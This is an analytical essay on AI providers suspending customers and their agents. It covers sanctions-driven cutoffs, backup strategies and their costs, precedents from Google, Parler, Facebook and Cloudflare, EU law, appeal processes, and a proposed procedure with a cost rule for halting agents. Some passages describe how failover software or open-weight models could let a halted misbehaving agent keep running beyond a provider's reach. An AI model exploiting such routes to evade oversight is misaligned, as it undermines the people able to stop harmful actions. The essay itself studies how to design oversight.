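The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft accepts that Khan was disconnected, but says it never stopped serving the court as a whole and was in contact with the court throughout. It is unclear from this who decided to disconnect him. Later that year, the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

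Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft email and Teams accounts in July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that it had paid for its licences, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither Indian nor American law required the cutoff. Microsoft restored the services about a week later and said it was discussing continuity with the EU. It has not publicly explained why European sanctions led it to cut off a company in India.

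The facts about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, are the most disputed. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk first said that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack in 2022. Musk replied that coverage there was never on and that he had refused a request to enable it, and Isaacson corrected the account. In July 2025 Reuters reported that, in a different episode, Musk had ordered a shutdown that cut off Ukrainian troops around Kherson during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Even by Musk's account of the Crimea episode, he decided whether Ukraine's military, which relied on Starlink, could use it there.

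The court and Nayara could find another email service within days, because email works much the same everywhere. An agent is harder to replace, because two models given the same instructions may call different tools or interpret an exception differently. A customer therefore has to test a substitute before trusting it with refunds.

### Ways to prepare

The choice of backup depends on the kind of cutoff a customer expects.

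| Backup | Model withdrawal | Mistaken ban | Government order against the provider | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Helps | No help | Helps if the order leaves it out | Shares the account and keys |
| Same model through a cloud reseller | No help | May help | No help if the order covers the model | The developer's rules still apply |
| Second provider | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the order covers both | Every change needs testing twice |
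| Open-weight model on the customer's hardware | Helps | Helps | Helps unless the order reaches the customer | Often a weaker model, and the customer handles security |

In June 2026, a company that could fall back to Opus 4.8 could keep working without a second provider. Belo, whose accounts Anthropic had suspended, would have needed a second provider. Either customer also needs its own copies of its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation histories.

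Customers can also ask providers for promises. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland, where European partners could use them if necessary. These commitments are stronger than those in the standard contracts for Claude and ChatGPT, but a promise to sue doesn't keep a service running during the case. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within five hours of receiving the government's letter.

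An AI provider could copy the Swiss arrangement by leaving a model's weights with an independent custodian, who would release them if the provider stopped serving its customers. Providers would have good reason to refuse, because the weights are among their most valuable property and they could not shut down copies after a release. A government that objected to foreigners using a model over the internet would almost certainly also object to sending the weights abroad.

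In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. Constantin reports that the French company Mistral has been building models for defence. A data centre in Frankfurt running Fable 5 would still have lost the model in June along with everyone else, so European customers also need a capable model whose developer isn't subject to US government orders. Its provider could still shut it off, or be ordered to by another government, though customers might trust them more.

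### What a backup is worth

Suppose a company would lose $100,000 for each day without its agents, and estimates a 2% chance each year of a 19-day outage, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 19 × $100,000, or $38,000 a year.

A backup would not save all of that. If the company needs a day to switch, it avoids 18 days of the outage, and if the substitute can do only three quarters of the work, it avoids three quarters of the loss on those days. The backup is worth its price when

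p × d × L × w > C

where *p* is the yearly chance of the outage, *d* the days avoided, *L* the loss per day, *w* the share of the work that the substitute can do and *C* the yearly cost of keeping it ready. Here the left side comes to $27,000. A second provider that costs $10,000 a year to maintain and test is a good purchase, and would be one even if the chance of an outage were only 0.75%. At $100,000 a year, the chance would have to be above 7.4%.

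The 2% is a guess, and it is hard to improve on after seeing only one such withdrawal. The average also doesn't reflect the danger to a company with $1 million in reserve, which would run out of money on the tenth day. Such a company could reasonably pay more than $27,000, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

Running an open-weight model all year is harder to justify. Renting eight suitable chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $175,000 a year. But the company could download the weights, test them occasionally and rent the chips only in an emergency. Renting them for nineteen days would cost about $9,100, plus the engineers' time. The chips might be unavailable if thousands of other customers tried to rent them that week, so a company that can't tolerate any interruption would have to reserve some in advance.

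### Who has actually switched

The clearest case of a large customer leaving a provider in 2026 is the Pentagon, which acted on its own leaders' orders. In early March, its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's removal within 180 days. In September, its chief technology officer said that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Even a customer with an enormous budget, a deadline and other suppliers waiting needed about six months. A small firm with one agent could move much faster, but a bank with hundreds of agents might not.

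There is much less evidence that other customers chose to leave after June. Indian developers lost Fable 5 overnight, and Legion LegalTech went to court over it, but neither fact shows that anyone permanently switched providers. The model was only three days old, so its loss was a weak test of whether customers would leave.

Anthropic could run a better test with its own records. It could compare customers in Canada or India, who had the most reason to fear another order about foreigners, with similar customers in the United States. If the foreign customers' usage grew more slowly after July, fear of another cutoff would be a likely cause. Usage figures would still not show which customers had set up a backup and never needed it.

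### Does distrust make agents harder to stop?

Customers who fear a mistaken or political cutoff may move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor or halt their agents. Too many unfair cutoffs could therefore leave the public less safe.

Suppose customers' agents seriously misbehave in 1,000 runs a year, and providers halt 600 of them in time. The providers then adopt stricter rules, and 10% of customers leave for models that no provider can halt. If misbehaviour is spread evenly across customers, the providers now see only 900 of these runs, and must halt two thirds of them, up from 60%, to stop as many as before. If the stricter rules raised that share to only 63%, the providers would halt 567 runs, and fewer would be stopped overall unless the customers who left stopped at least 33 themselves.

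Most customers probably won't leave while hosted models remain clearly better. Suppose the company in the outage example gives its agents 100,000 jobs a year, and each failed job costs $20 of staff time. An open-weight model that fails on ten more jobs in every hundred would cost it an extra $200,000 a year, far more than the $38,000 it expects to lose from an outage. If the gap were below 1.9 jobs in a hundred, avoiding that expected loss would justify switching, assuming the two models cost the same to run. The case for switching therefore gets stronger as open-weight models improve. For some tasks the gap may already be small. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and Moonshot has released other Kimi models with open weights.

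Most customers who leave over unfair cutoffs are also not dangerous. Criminals already have reason to avoid providers, who might correctly ban them, and a better appeals process wouldn't bring them back. An honest company that leaves can usually stop its own agents if it is watching them. Its departure could still help criminals indirectly, because its money and its engineers' work would go into improving models that anyone can download.

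Backups create a more immediate problem. Many companies will use a hosted model for daily work and have their software switch to another when it fails. If that software treats every error alike, it will also switch when a provider has deliberately halted an agent for attacking someone's network, and the attack will continue on the second model within seconds. The software should switch automatically when a provider is overloaded or has withdrawn a model. After a refusal or a ban, it should stop the agent and call a person, who can check what the agent was doing and start the backup if the provider has made a mistake. This check would have delayed a company like Belo by a few minutes.

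The Pentagon's search for a replacement suggests another way distrust can reduce safety. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever have a veto. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. A customer that large can choose a provider that promises not to refuse, so it doesn't need a model that nobody can halt. Other providers that want its business then have a reason to make the same promise.

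## Notice, reasons and appeal: rules from earlier platform bans

Internet companies banned customers for years before anyone sold access to AI agents, and some of those customers publicly contested their bans. In each of the four disputes below, the company left out a different safeguard. Campaigners and the European Union have since written rules on notice, reasons and appeals, but few of those rules clearly protect someone who loses access to Claude or ChatGPT.

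### An appeal without the evidence

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked for pictures before a video appointment, and Mark's wife sent some of the ones he had taken. Mark's phone had copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child abuse. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reports that a human moderator would have checked the photos before Google locked the account and reported him. Google's notice to Mark mentioned "harmful content" and linked to a list of possible reasons.

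Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google ran his phone service, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal a few days later without saying why. The San Francisco police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. Mark sent the report to Google, which again refused to restore his account. Much the same thing happened to a father in Houston.

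Mark appealed, but he didn't know the case against him. Google later told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos and had also found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer open it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son waking up one morning. He might have convinced a reviewer of this if Google had mentioned the video during his appeal.

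Google has since improved the process somewhat. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) quotes a later article by Kashmir Hill, the reporter who broke the story, about a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She needed weeks to work out what Google objected to and four months to recover her account, and she got it back only after the newspaper raised her case. According to podcast hosts Douek and Stamos, Google then promised to tell suspended users more about the reason. Hill told Pixel Envy that neither father recovered his account, though one retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police (*From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*).

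The digital rights group EFF criticised Google for refusing to return Mark's data even after the mistake was clear. Google could reasonably worry about sending someone images that might be illegal, but that doesn't explain why it kept his contacts. Google still blocks downloads after some violations, and for some it limits the number of appeals it will review.

### One day's notice

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had 15 million accounts and ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the site just before midnight the next day. AWS's reason was that Parler had no effective way to remove posts inciting violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

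Parler sued on 11 January, hours after going offline, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore service, because the next clause of the contract let AWS immediately suspend or terminate a customer in breach. She also noted that Parler had made no free speech claim, since the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

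AWS had given Parler a reason, and *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says AWS had complained to Parler several times before. But no independent party reviewed the case until Parler was offline, and Rothstein ruled ten days after the shutdown. Parler said it faced "extinction", but weakened that claim by admitting that money could make up for much of the harm. It came back in February with another host.

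AWS had a strong reason to hurry, because many people feared more violence before the presidential inauguration on 20 January. A provider that suspends a freelance security tester over ambiguous questions usually has no such reason. But a court would probably read its contract the same way, since Anthropic and OpenAI can also suspend a business without first giving it 30 days to correct a breach.

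### A penalty with no end date

Facebook removed two of Donald Trump's posts during the Capitol attack and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", and two weeks later it referred the case to the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions. The board's ruling on a case binds the company, but its wider recommendations don't.

In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Oversight Board agreed in May 2021 that Trump's posts broke Facebook's rules and that the risk of violence justified an immediate suspension, but it objected to the open-ended length. Facebook's published penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. An indefinite suspension was not among them, and Trump was given no criteria for getting his account back.

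The board refused to choose a penalty and gave Facebook six months to do so. On the day of the ruling, Facebook's head of global affairs welcomed the board's support for the suspension and acknowledged its criticism (Clegg, 2021, *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*). A month later Facebook set the suspension at two years, after which it would assess whether the risk to public safety had receded. It restored the accounts in early 2023.

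Suspensions by AI providers can have the same fault, because the providers' business contracts don't limit how long a suspension may last. The board also recommended that Facebook tell users how many violations it had recorded against them and what would happen after the next one. Similar information from Anthropic would help the freelancer, who can see each blocked request but not whether Anthropic is counting them.

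A board like this could not hear most appeals against AI providers, since Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and the Trump decision took more than three months. But it could correct a faulty rule that affects thousands of users, such as one that treats a Russian passport as proof of being in Russia.

### Cloudflare as its own judge

Cloudflare protects websites from floods of traffic that attackers send to knock them offline. In 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, under a clause that let it terminate users at its "sole discretion". In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, explained that the tipping point came when the site's operators claimed that the company secretly shared their ideology. He then criticised his own decision. He argued that due process means people can know a system's rules before they take part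 in it, and that decisions are public and not arbitrary.

Cloudflare also dropped the forum 8chan in 2019. According to Prince and Starzak in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, authoritarian governments made many more attempts to get the company to drop human rights organisations after both terminations, often quoting Cloudflare's own explanations. By August 2022 Prince and Starzak had decided that Cloudflare shouldn't have the power to cut customers off from its security services. They compared these services to a telephone line, since a phone company doesn't cut off a customer for saying racist things.

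Days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing transgender people. Prince wrote in *Blocking Kiwifarms* that threats on the site had become an immediate danger to human life and that the police were moving too slowly. He wanted a way for companies like his to get a quick decision from legal authorities in an emergency. "Unfortunately, that mechanism does not exist," he wrote, so Cloudflare decided alone.

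Kiwi Farms complained that Cloudflare had discussed nothing with it and had sent only a "vague suspension notice" (quoted in Initial Charge, *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms*, 2022). Cloudflare also hadn't said whether the site could return if it removed the threats. The forum's operator eventually built his own defences. Yen notes in *Cutting a Hydra’s Head* (2025) that the forum stayed online in November 2025 when a Cloudflare outage disrupted many other sites.

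Cloudflare made an emergency exception to its policy within days of explaining it, which suggests that a company should decide in advance how it will handle emergencies. The telephone comparison works less well for AI because a model can write a criminal's malware, whereas a phone company only carries the criminal's words. An AI provider that never cut anyone off would therefore do much more of the harm itself than a phone company would.

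### The Santa Clara Principles

In 2018, a group of campaigners and academics published *The Santa Clara Principles*, three short principles for bans and removals that cover numbers, notice and appeal. Fourteen organisations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and EFF, wrote a longer second edition in 2020 and 2021 after consulting more than 50 organisations and individuals.

Under the second edition, a notice should identify the content that broke the rules, the clause it broke, and whether software, another user or a government flagged it. The company should name any government involved unless the law forbids it. The notice should also explain how to appeal, in a form that users can still read after losing their accounts. The letter that the banned Claude user in Georgia published would not meet these requirements because it mentioned only "a large number of signals".

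On appeal, a person who had no part in the original decision should review the case. The user should be able to submit new information, learn how long the process will take and receive reasons for the result. The freelancer could submit the contract with the website's owner, which the original signals would not have included.

Companies should also publish how many accounts they restored without an appeal. OpenAI's updates on its wrongful suspensions in June 2026 omitted this number.

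Detailed reasons can help an attacker. If a provider tells a fraudster that it noticed the same phone number on three accounts, the fraudster will buy more phone numbers. The principles let companies withhold notice in cases of spam, phishing and malware, as long as they publish these exceptions. The malware exception is much harder for an AI provider to apply, because an honest security tester's work can look like malware development. The provider could tell the freelancer which conversation it objected to, and under which rule, without revealing how its classifier works.

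The principles are voluntary. Google is one of twelve large companies that have endorsed them, but Mark still wasn't told why his appeal was refused.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act turned several of these ideas into law. A company's duties depend on the kind of service it runs. A hosting service stores information at its users' request, and an online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information public.

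| Duty | What the user gets | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The facts, the rule, any use of automation, and ways to challenge the decision | Hosting services |
| Complaint handling | At least six months to complain free of charge, and a decision that software doesn't make alone | Online platforms, except small companies |
| Outside dispute settlement | A non-binding decision from a certified body, normally within 90 days | Online platforms, except small companies |
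| Prior warning | A warning before a suspension for frequently posting clearly illegal content | Online platforms, except small companies |

If the duty to give reasons had applied to Mark, it would have helped him, because Google would have had to tell him which facts it relied on. But he probably couldn't have taken a refused complaint to an outside body, because his photos were private backups, and a service that only stores private files is a hosting service, not an online platform. Even users who can go to an outside body may gain little, since Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, seldom gets the content it needs in account suspension cases.

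The duty to give reasons covers action against information the user provided. It would cover a ban for asking how to build a weapon, but might not cover one for opening an account in an unsupported country.

### Whether the act protects chatbot users

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing the service's risks to fundamental rights and users' mental health. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web.

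This doesn't settle what OpenAI owes a banned user. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services and the complaint rules apply to online platforms, but the act doesn't clearly place search engines in either group. Search engines do have a more general duty to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. A wrongly banned user could argue that the ban breached this duty, but this duty doesn't give them a specific right to an explanation.

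In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service too. The act recognises only three basic kinds of service, and the other two merely transmit information or store it briefly to speed up delivery. ChatGPT keeps prompts so that users can return to old conversations, which Lorente and Gardhouse treat as storage at the user's request. Hacker and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the model produces the text, not the user. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the answers but reply that users write the prompts.

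If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, OpenAI must give reasons when it bans someone over a saved chat. The complaint rules would still apply only to the parts of ChatGPT that make users' information public. They think this includes custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up and share, but not private prompts. So a user banned over a public custom GPT might be able to complain to an outside body, but a user banned over a private conversation could not.

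In its February 2026 report under the act, Anthropic wrote that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai were covered, but didn't list them. Web search is probably one, since Anthropic described blocking illegal web addresses through its search supplier. The Commission hasn't designated Claude, and a regulator or court could decide that the act covers more of Claude.ai than Anthropic says.

The designation may still help users indirectly. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have to assess risks from the chat function as a system related to search, even though the Commission hasn't designated it separately. It also explains that approved researchers will be able to request data on serious risks and on how well OpenAI reduces them. A researcher might use this right to request a sample of bans and estimate how many were wrong,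 which nobody outside the company can do now.

The protection looks weakest for API customers. The Commission's announcement concerns ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API, and a customer whose program sends a prompt and receives an answer hasn't obviously asked the provider to store anything. Providers often keep the text for a while to look for abuse, but they do so for their own purposes. A firm that uses Anthropic's Managed Agents, where Anthropic keeps the session log and uploaded files for the customer, would have a better argument that it is using a hosting service.

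EU data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. Someone who loses an account they need for work might qualify. Companies can't use this right because the law protects individuals' personal data.

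### Rules for businesses that sell through platforms

The EU's platform-to-business regulation, adopted in 2019, looks more promising for the holiday flats firm. If a booking site removes one of the firm's listings, it must give its reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The site must normally give 30 days' notice before closing the firm's whole account, though it can act sooner if the law requires it or the firm has repeatedly broken the rules. Larger sites must also offer a free complaints process and name outside mediators.

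The firm probably can't use these rules against Anthropic. They cover services that help businesses offer goods or services to consumers, and search engines under separate provisions. Claude only helps the firm answer guests who come through the booking site. The same firm could get 30 days' notice before losing its listings but no notice before losing the agent that handles its bookings. A shop inside a chatbot, where businesses sold directly to consumers, would be much closer to what the regulation covers.

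Even these rules may not last, because the Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a larger revision of EU digital law, described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The regulation was still in force in March 2026, when Göhsl (2026) pointed out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that lawmakers would first have to revise the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the regulation's definitions.

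### Appealing to Anthropic and OpenAI

Because the law guarantees so little, most banned users depend on what the provider offers. At Anthropic, a banned person logs in to claude.ai with the banned account and fills in an appeal form, which goes to the company's Safeguards team. The same screen lets people on individual plans export their data or delete the account without contacting anyone, which Mark could not do at Google. Anthropic may restrict the export after some violations.

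An organisation that Anthropic has paused because of unusual activity can also seek review. A member whose own account is in good standing can log in and click "Request a review". This would help a company like Belo, unless Anthropic had also banned its employees individually.

Users can contest a warning by email. For API customers, warnings depend on how much suspicious activity Anthropic has seen across the whole account. Anthropic doesn't state the thresholds, so a deployer with 5,000 users can't tell how close their combined activity is to triggering a warning.

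Anthropic doesn't promise to answer an appeal by a deadline, give reasons for the result, or have someone new review the case. On its help page, it warns that replies are slower than normal and asks for patience, but a firm whose agent has stopped issuing refunds needs a quick answer.

OpenAI's terms for individuals let users who think they were banned by mistake appeal through customer support, but set no deadline for a reply. A business can also use the dispute procedure in its contract, though that can take far longer than OpenAI took to reverse its wrongful suspensions in June 2026.

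### Should providers have the duties of a power company?

American law has long given some customers a right to challenge a cutoff before it happens. In the early 1970s Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis that had two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the city's utility sent them two sets of bills. Mary Craft missed work several times to try to sort out the problem at its offices. The utility cut them off five times in 1973. In its notices, it warned them that they would lose service if they didn't pay, but didn't explain how to dispute a bill.

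In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the city's utility had violated the Constitution. State law allowed the utility to disconnect customers only for good cause, so they had a legal right to continued service that it could not take away without due process. Before cutting someone off, the utility had to explain how to object and offer a meeting with an employee with the authority to correct mistakes. The dissenters thought customers hardly needed to be told that they could complain about a wrong bill.

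The ruling doesn't bind Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Constitution's due process rules apply to governments, and the Memphis utility belonged to the city. Four years earlier, in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the court had refused to apply them to a privately owned power company, even though the state heavily regulated it and it had at least a partial monopoly. An AI provider with several competitors is even less like a government.

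Lawmakers could still impose similar duties on private companies, as many states have for private utilities. The argument for doing so with AI is that companies such as Belo and Legion LegalTech now rely on a model for their daily work, as businesses came to rely on electricity.

Providers can reply that losing a chatbot rarely endangers anyone's health, while losing heat in winter can. A household in Memphis couldn't choose another electricity company, but a banned customer can often switch to another model the same day. If a law made bans slow and expensive, a provider might also serve an attacker for longer.

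Competition protects some customers much better than others. A student who uses Claude to check essays can open a ChatGPT account in minutes. Mark also had many other email services available, but none could return his photos or his old phone number. A deployer with months of tests and instructions written for one model is somewhere in between.

The reply about attackers is stronger, but it mainly concerns when the hearing happens. The Memphis utility could hear from the Crafts before cutting off their service because an unpaid bill is not an emergency. If an agent is stealing data, the provider has to stop it before hearing from the customer. That doesn't justify denying the customer a hearing altogether, or postponing it when the dispute is about an unpaid bill or a subscription login.

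The duty in *Craft* is modest, so a model doesn't need to be as essential as electricity to justify it. The court required the utility to let customers speak to someone who could fix an error, but not to serve people who refused to pay. If Anthropic had spent 15 minutes talking to each of the 398,000 people who appealed in the first half of 2026, it would have needed about 100 full-time staff. It would have needed fewer if it had first set aside the appeals that obviously came from spammers.

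## A procedure for suspending an agent

Some people who have lost AI accounts are campaigning for better procedures. No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began after Anthropic banned the father of a member named Amy. He lived in California and paid for Claude Max. The notice cited suspicious signals and the usage policy but no particular act. According to the campaign, he appealed and sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks without hearing from a person. In its final reply, Anthropic refused to restore his account because of "a violation of our Usage Policy" but didn't identify the violation.

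The campaign demands clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban and a way to regain an account. *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, by gck1, describes a separate petition for Anthropic to review bans manually, hear appeals fairly and restore legitimate accounts. In *Urgent*, a post on Google's AI forum, a paying subscriber made similar requests and also wanted a formal record of the suspension.

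Meta's users have the same complaints. One told the Oversight Board (2026) that Meta had permanently disabled their accounts without a working appeal, and that they were waiting for an answer to a lawyer's letter. They wrote that a fair review "should not depend on financial resources, legal literacy, or legal representation." Another comment to the Board opposed permanent bans for a single violation and cited a petition with over 56,000 signatures about wrongful bans.

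All of these people are telling their own side, and Anthropic may have been right to ban Amy's father. Even if it was, he needed to know which rule he had broken so that he could contest the ban or avoid breaking the rule again. But No AI Lockout's demands suit chatbot users better than businesses that run agents, because they set no deadline for a review and don't address what happens when an agent stops halfway through a job.

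### Nine steps

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supplies some of the missing parts in its review process for people who lose accounts while testing models. The table combines its ideas with the campaigns' demands and the older rules for internet platforms. The parts marked "Synthesis" follow from the evidence about agents and were not proposed by any outside source.

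| Step | What the provider does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | Looks for independent evidence and for an innocent explanation | Synthesis; Longpre and colleagues for researchers |
| Choose the narrowest effective response | Restricts one tool, key or user before the whole customer | O'Brien and colleagues' graded measures; No AI Lockout on warnings |
| Decide whether to halt first | Compares the expected cost of waiting with that of halting | Synthesis |
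| Stop the agent safely | Allows a controlled stop unless the next action could do the harm | Synthesis, with O'Brien and colleagues' advice on critical services |
| Give reasons | Sends a statement of reasons | *The Santa Clara Principles*; No AI Lockout |
| Preserve data | Lets the customer export work and keeps the evidence for an appeal | No AI Lockout on exports; synthesis on evidence |
| Review | Gives the case to somebody new, with a deadline | *The Santa Clara Principles*; Longpre and colleagues |
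| Restore or compensate | Reverses the cutoff and pays for the lost time | Longpre and colleagues on restoring accounts; synthesis on payment |
| Publish totals | Reports bans, appeals, reversals and delays | *The Santa Clara Principles* |

In an emergency, a provider may have to skip the early steps. If it sees an agent stealing data, it may have no time to seek more evidence, hear the customer or wait for a safe stopping point. It can still complete every step that follows the halt, so the emergency doesn't justify leaving the customer without an explanation a week later. Secrecy undermines these later steps, because a customer who gets no reasons can't say anything useful to a reviewer.

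### Confirming the signal

Suppose one night the flats firm's agent starts sending guest records to a web address it has never used before. A thief may have the firm's API key, a guest's email may have tricked the agent, or the firm may be moving to new booking software.

The provider could check whether requests on that key had also begun arriving from an unfamiliar network, or whether the same address had appeared in attacks on other customers. A second check can make weak evidence much stronger. In the earlier example, where only 0.1% of accounts were abusive, 16% of flags were correct. If a second check of those flagged accounts catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent users, 78% of the accounts flagged by both checks will be abusive. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two classifiers run on the same conversation will often make the same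 ones.

If the evidence holds up, the provider can look for a measure short of full suspension. It could revoke a stolen key, or block the tool that sends the records and let the agent keep answering guests. For some violations, OpenAI already warns users and gives them a set time to change what they are doing before it deactivates an account.

The response also has to be broad enough to work. Closing only one account in the Alibaba campaign would have left the other 3,500 or so active.

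### When to halt first

The provider then has to decide whether to halt the agent before hearing from the firm. Let *p* be the probability that the abuse is real, *h* the harm it would do each hour, and *c* the hourly cost of a halt to an innocent user. An hour's wait costs *p × h* on average, and an hour's halt costs *(1 − p) × c*. The provider should halt at once when

p × h > (1 − p) × c

The figures in these two cases are invented.

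| | Suspected data theft | Suspected spam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of abuse (*p*) | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Hourly harm if real (*h*) | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Hourly cost to an innocent user (*c*) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting an hour | $15,000 | $100 |
| Expected cost of halting for an hour | $1,400 | $1,960 |
| Decision | Halt | Warn first |

In the data theft case, the provider should halt the agent even though the user is probably innocent. The two expected losses are equal when *p* is *c ÷ (h + c)*, which is about 4% for the data theft and 29% for the spam.

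The provider could instead block only the suspected spam agent's email tool. If this costs an innocent user $50 an hour instead of $2,000, the expected cost of acting falls to $49, which is less than the $100 expected cost of waiting. The provider should therefore block the tool immediately, even though the same evidence would not justify halting the whole agent.

Slow reviews also affect whether a provider should warn the customer before halting an agent. The rule compares one hour of waiting with one hour of halting, but a customer who could answer a warning within an hour may have to wait 15 hours for a review after a halt, as Belo did. The expected cost of halting the suspected data thief would then be 15 × $1,400, or $21,000, against $15,000 for waiting an hour. In this example, the provider should warn first if its reviews take longer than about 11 hours. A provider that wants to halt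 agents without warning therefore needs staff who can hear from the customer soon afterwards, including at night.

### Where the rule fails

The rule gives absurd results for catastrophic harm. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic that did $10 billion of damage an hour. With *c* still at $2,000, the provider should halt any user whose chance of planning this exceeds one in five million. Nobody can tell a biologist whose chance is one in a million from one whose chance is one in fifty million, so the provider would end up halting every biologist.

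For harms like this, the provider would do better to distinguish a dangerous subject from a dangerous act. A question about viruses might trigger a fallback to a weaker model, as most biology requests did when Fable 5 launched. Specific evidence of a dangerous act, such as a request for help making a known pathogen spread more easily, would justify an immediate halt without any calculation. The provider should then review the case within hours, because some of those asking will be vaccine researchers.

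Some harms, such as the loss of Mark's photographs of his child's early years or a patient's death after a hospital's agent stops, can't sensibly be given a value in *c*. When stopping an agent and leaving it running could both endanger lives, the provider and the hospital need to agree in advance on who can order a halt.

The harm per hour may also change quickly. A thief who copies a database in 20 minutes does nearly all the damage in the first hour, so a halt in the second hour achieves little. A halt can also cause harm if it leaves payments half recorded.

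The provider also has a biased view of the numbers. Anthropic's business contract excludes liability for the consequences of a suspension, so most of *c* falls on the customer, while a major attack could bring the provider lawsuits and government attention. This encourages the provider to halt agents too readily, except perhaps when the suspect is one of its largest customers. Providers should record their estimates of *p*, *h* and *c* when they act. A reviewer could then compare a year of estimates with what happened and check whether about 30% of the cases rated at 30% were real.

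### Stopping, explaining and keeping the records

If there is time for a controlled stop, the agent can finish its bookkeeping before it halts. The provider then needs to send the firm an explanation, using a contact whose account it hasn't suspended. For the flats firm, a useful explanation would be short, giving the time of the transfer, the address that received the records and the rule against data theft. The provider would also explain that it had blocked only one tool, how the firm could reply and when to expect a decision.

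A suspension also needs its own error code, so that the firm's software doesn't treat it as a server overload and switch the job to another provider.

No AI Lockout reports that Amy's father could not view or export his old conversations, though his case may predate the export option that Anthropic now offers on individual plans. A business whose agent ran in Managed Agents would also need the session log to finish the job by hand and to show a reviewer what the agent was doing. The provider should keep that log until the appeal deadline has passed, even if it would normally delete it sooner.

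### Review, repair and published totals

A banned customer's appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. Longpre and colleagues suggest a standard deadline for appeals, such as 30 days. That may suit a researcher whose study takes a year, but a business with a stopped agent needs a decision within hours. A provider could set deadlines according to what the customer is losing, so that an appeal over an agent that handles refunds is decided sooner than one over an account opened yesterday.

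If the provider was wrong, it should restore the keys, subscriptions, credits and files as well as the login. It should also delete the violation from the customer's record, so that the mistake doesn't count towards another ban.

No AI Lockout doesn't demand compensation, perhaps because its supporters mainly want their accounts back. Anthropic could afford to pay some. At $100 for each of the 42,000 bans it reversed in the first half of 2026, the total would have been $4.2 million. Payments of $100 wouldn't come close to covering the losses of a company like Belo, but they would give the provider a reason to make fewer mistakes. They would also give it a reason to reject valid appeals, so somebody outside the company would have to check a sample of the rejections.

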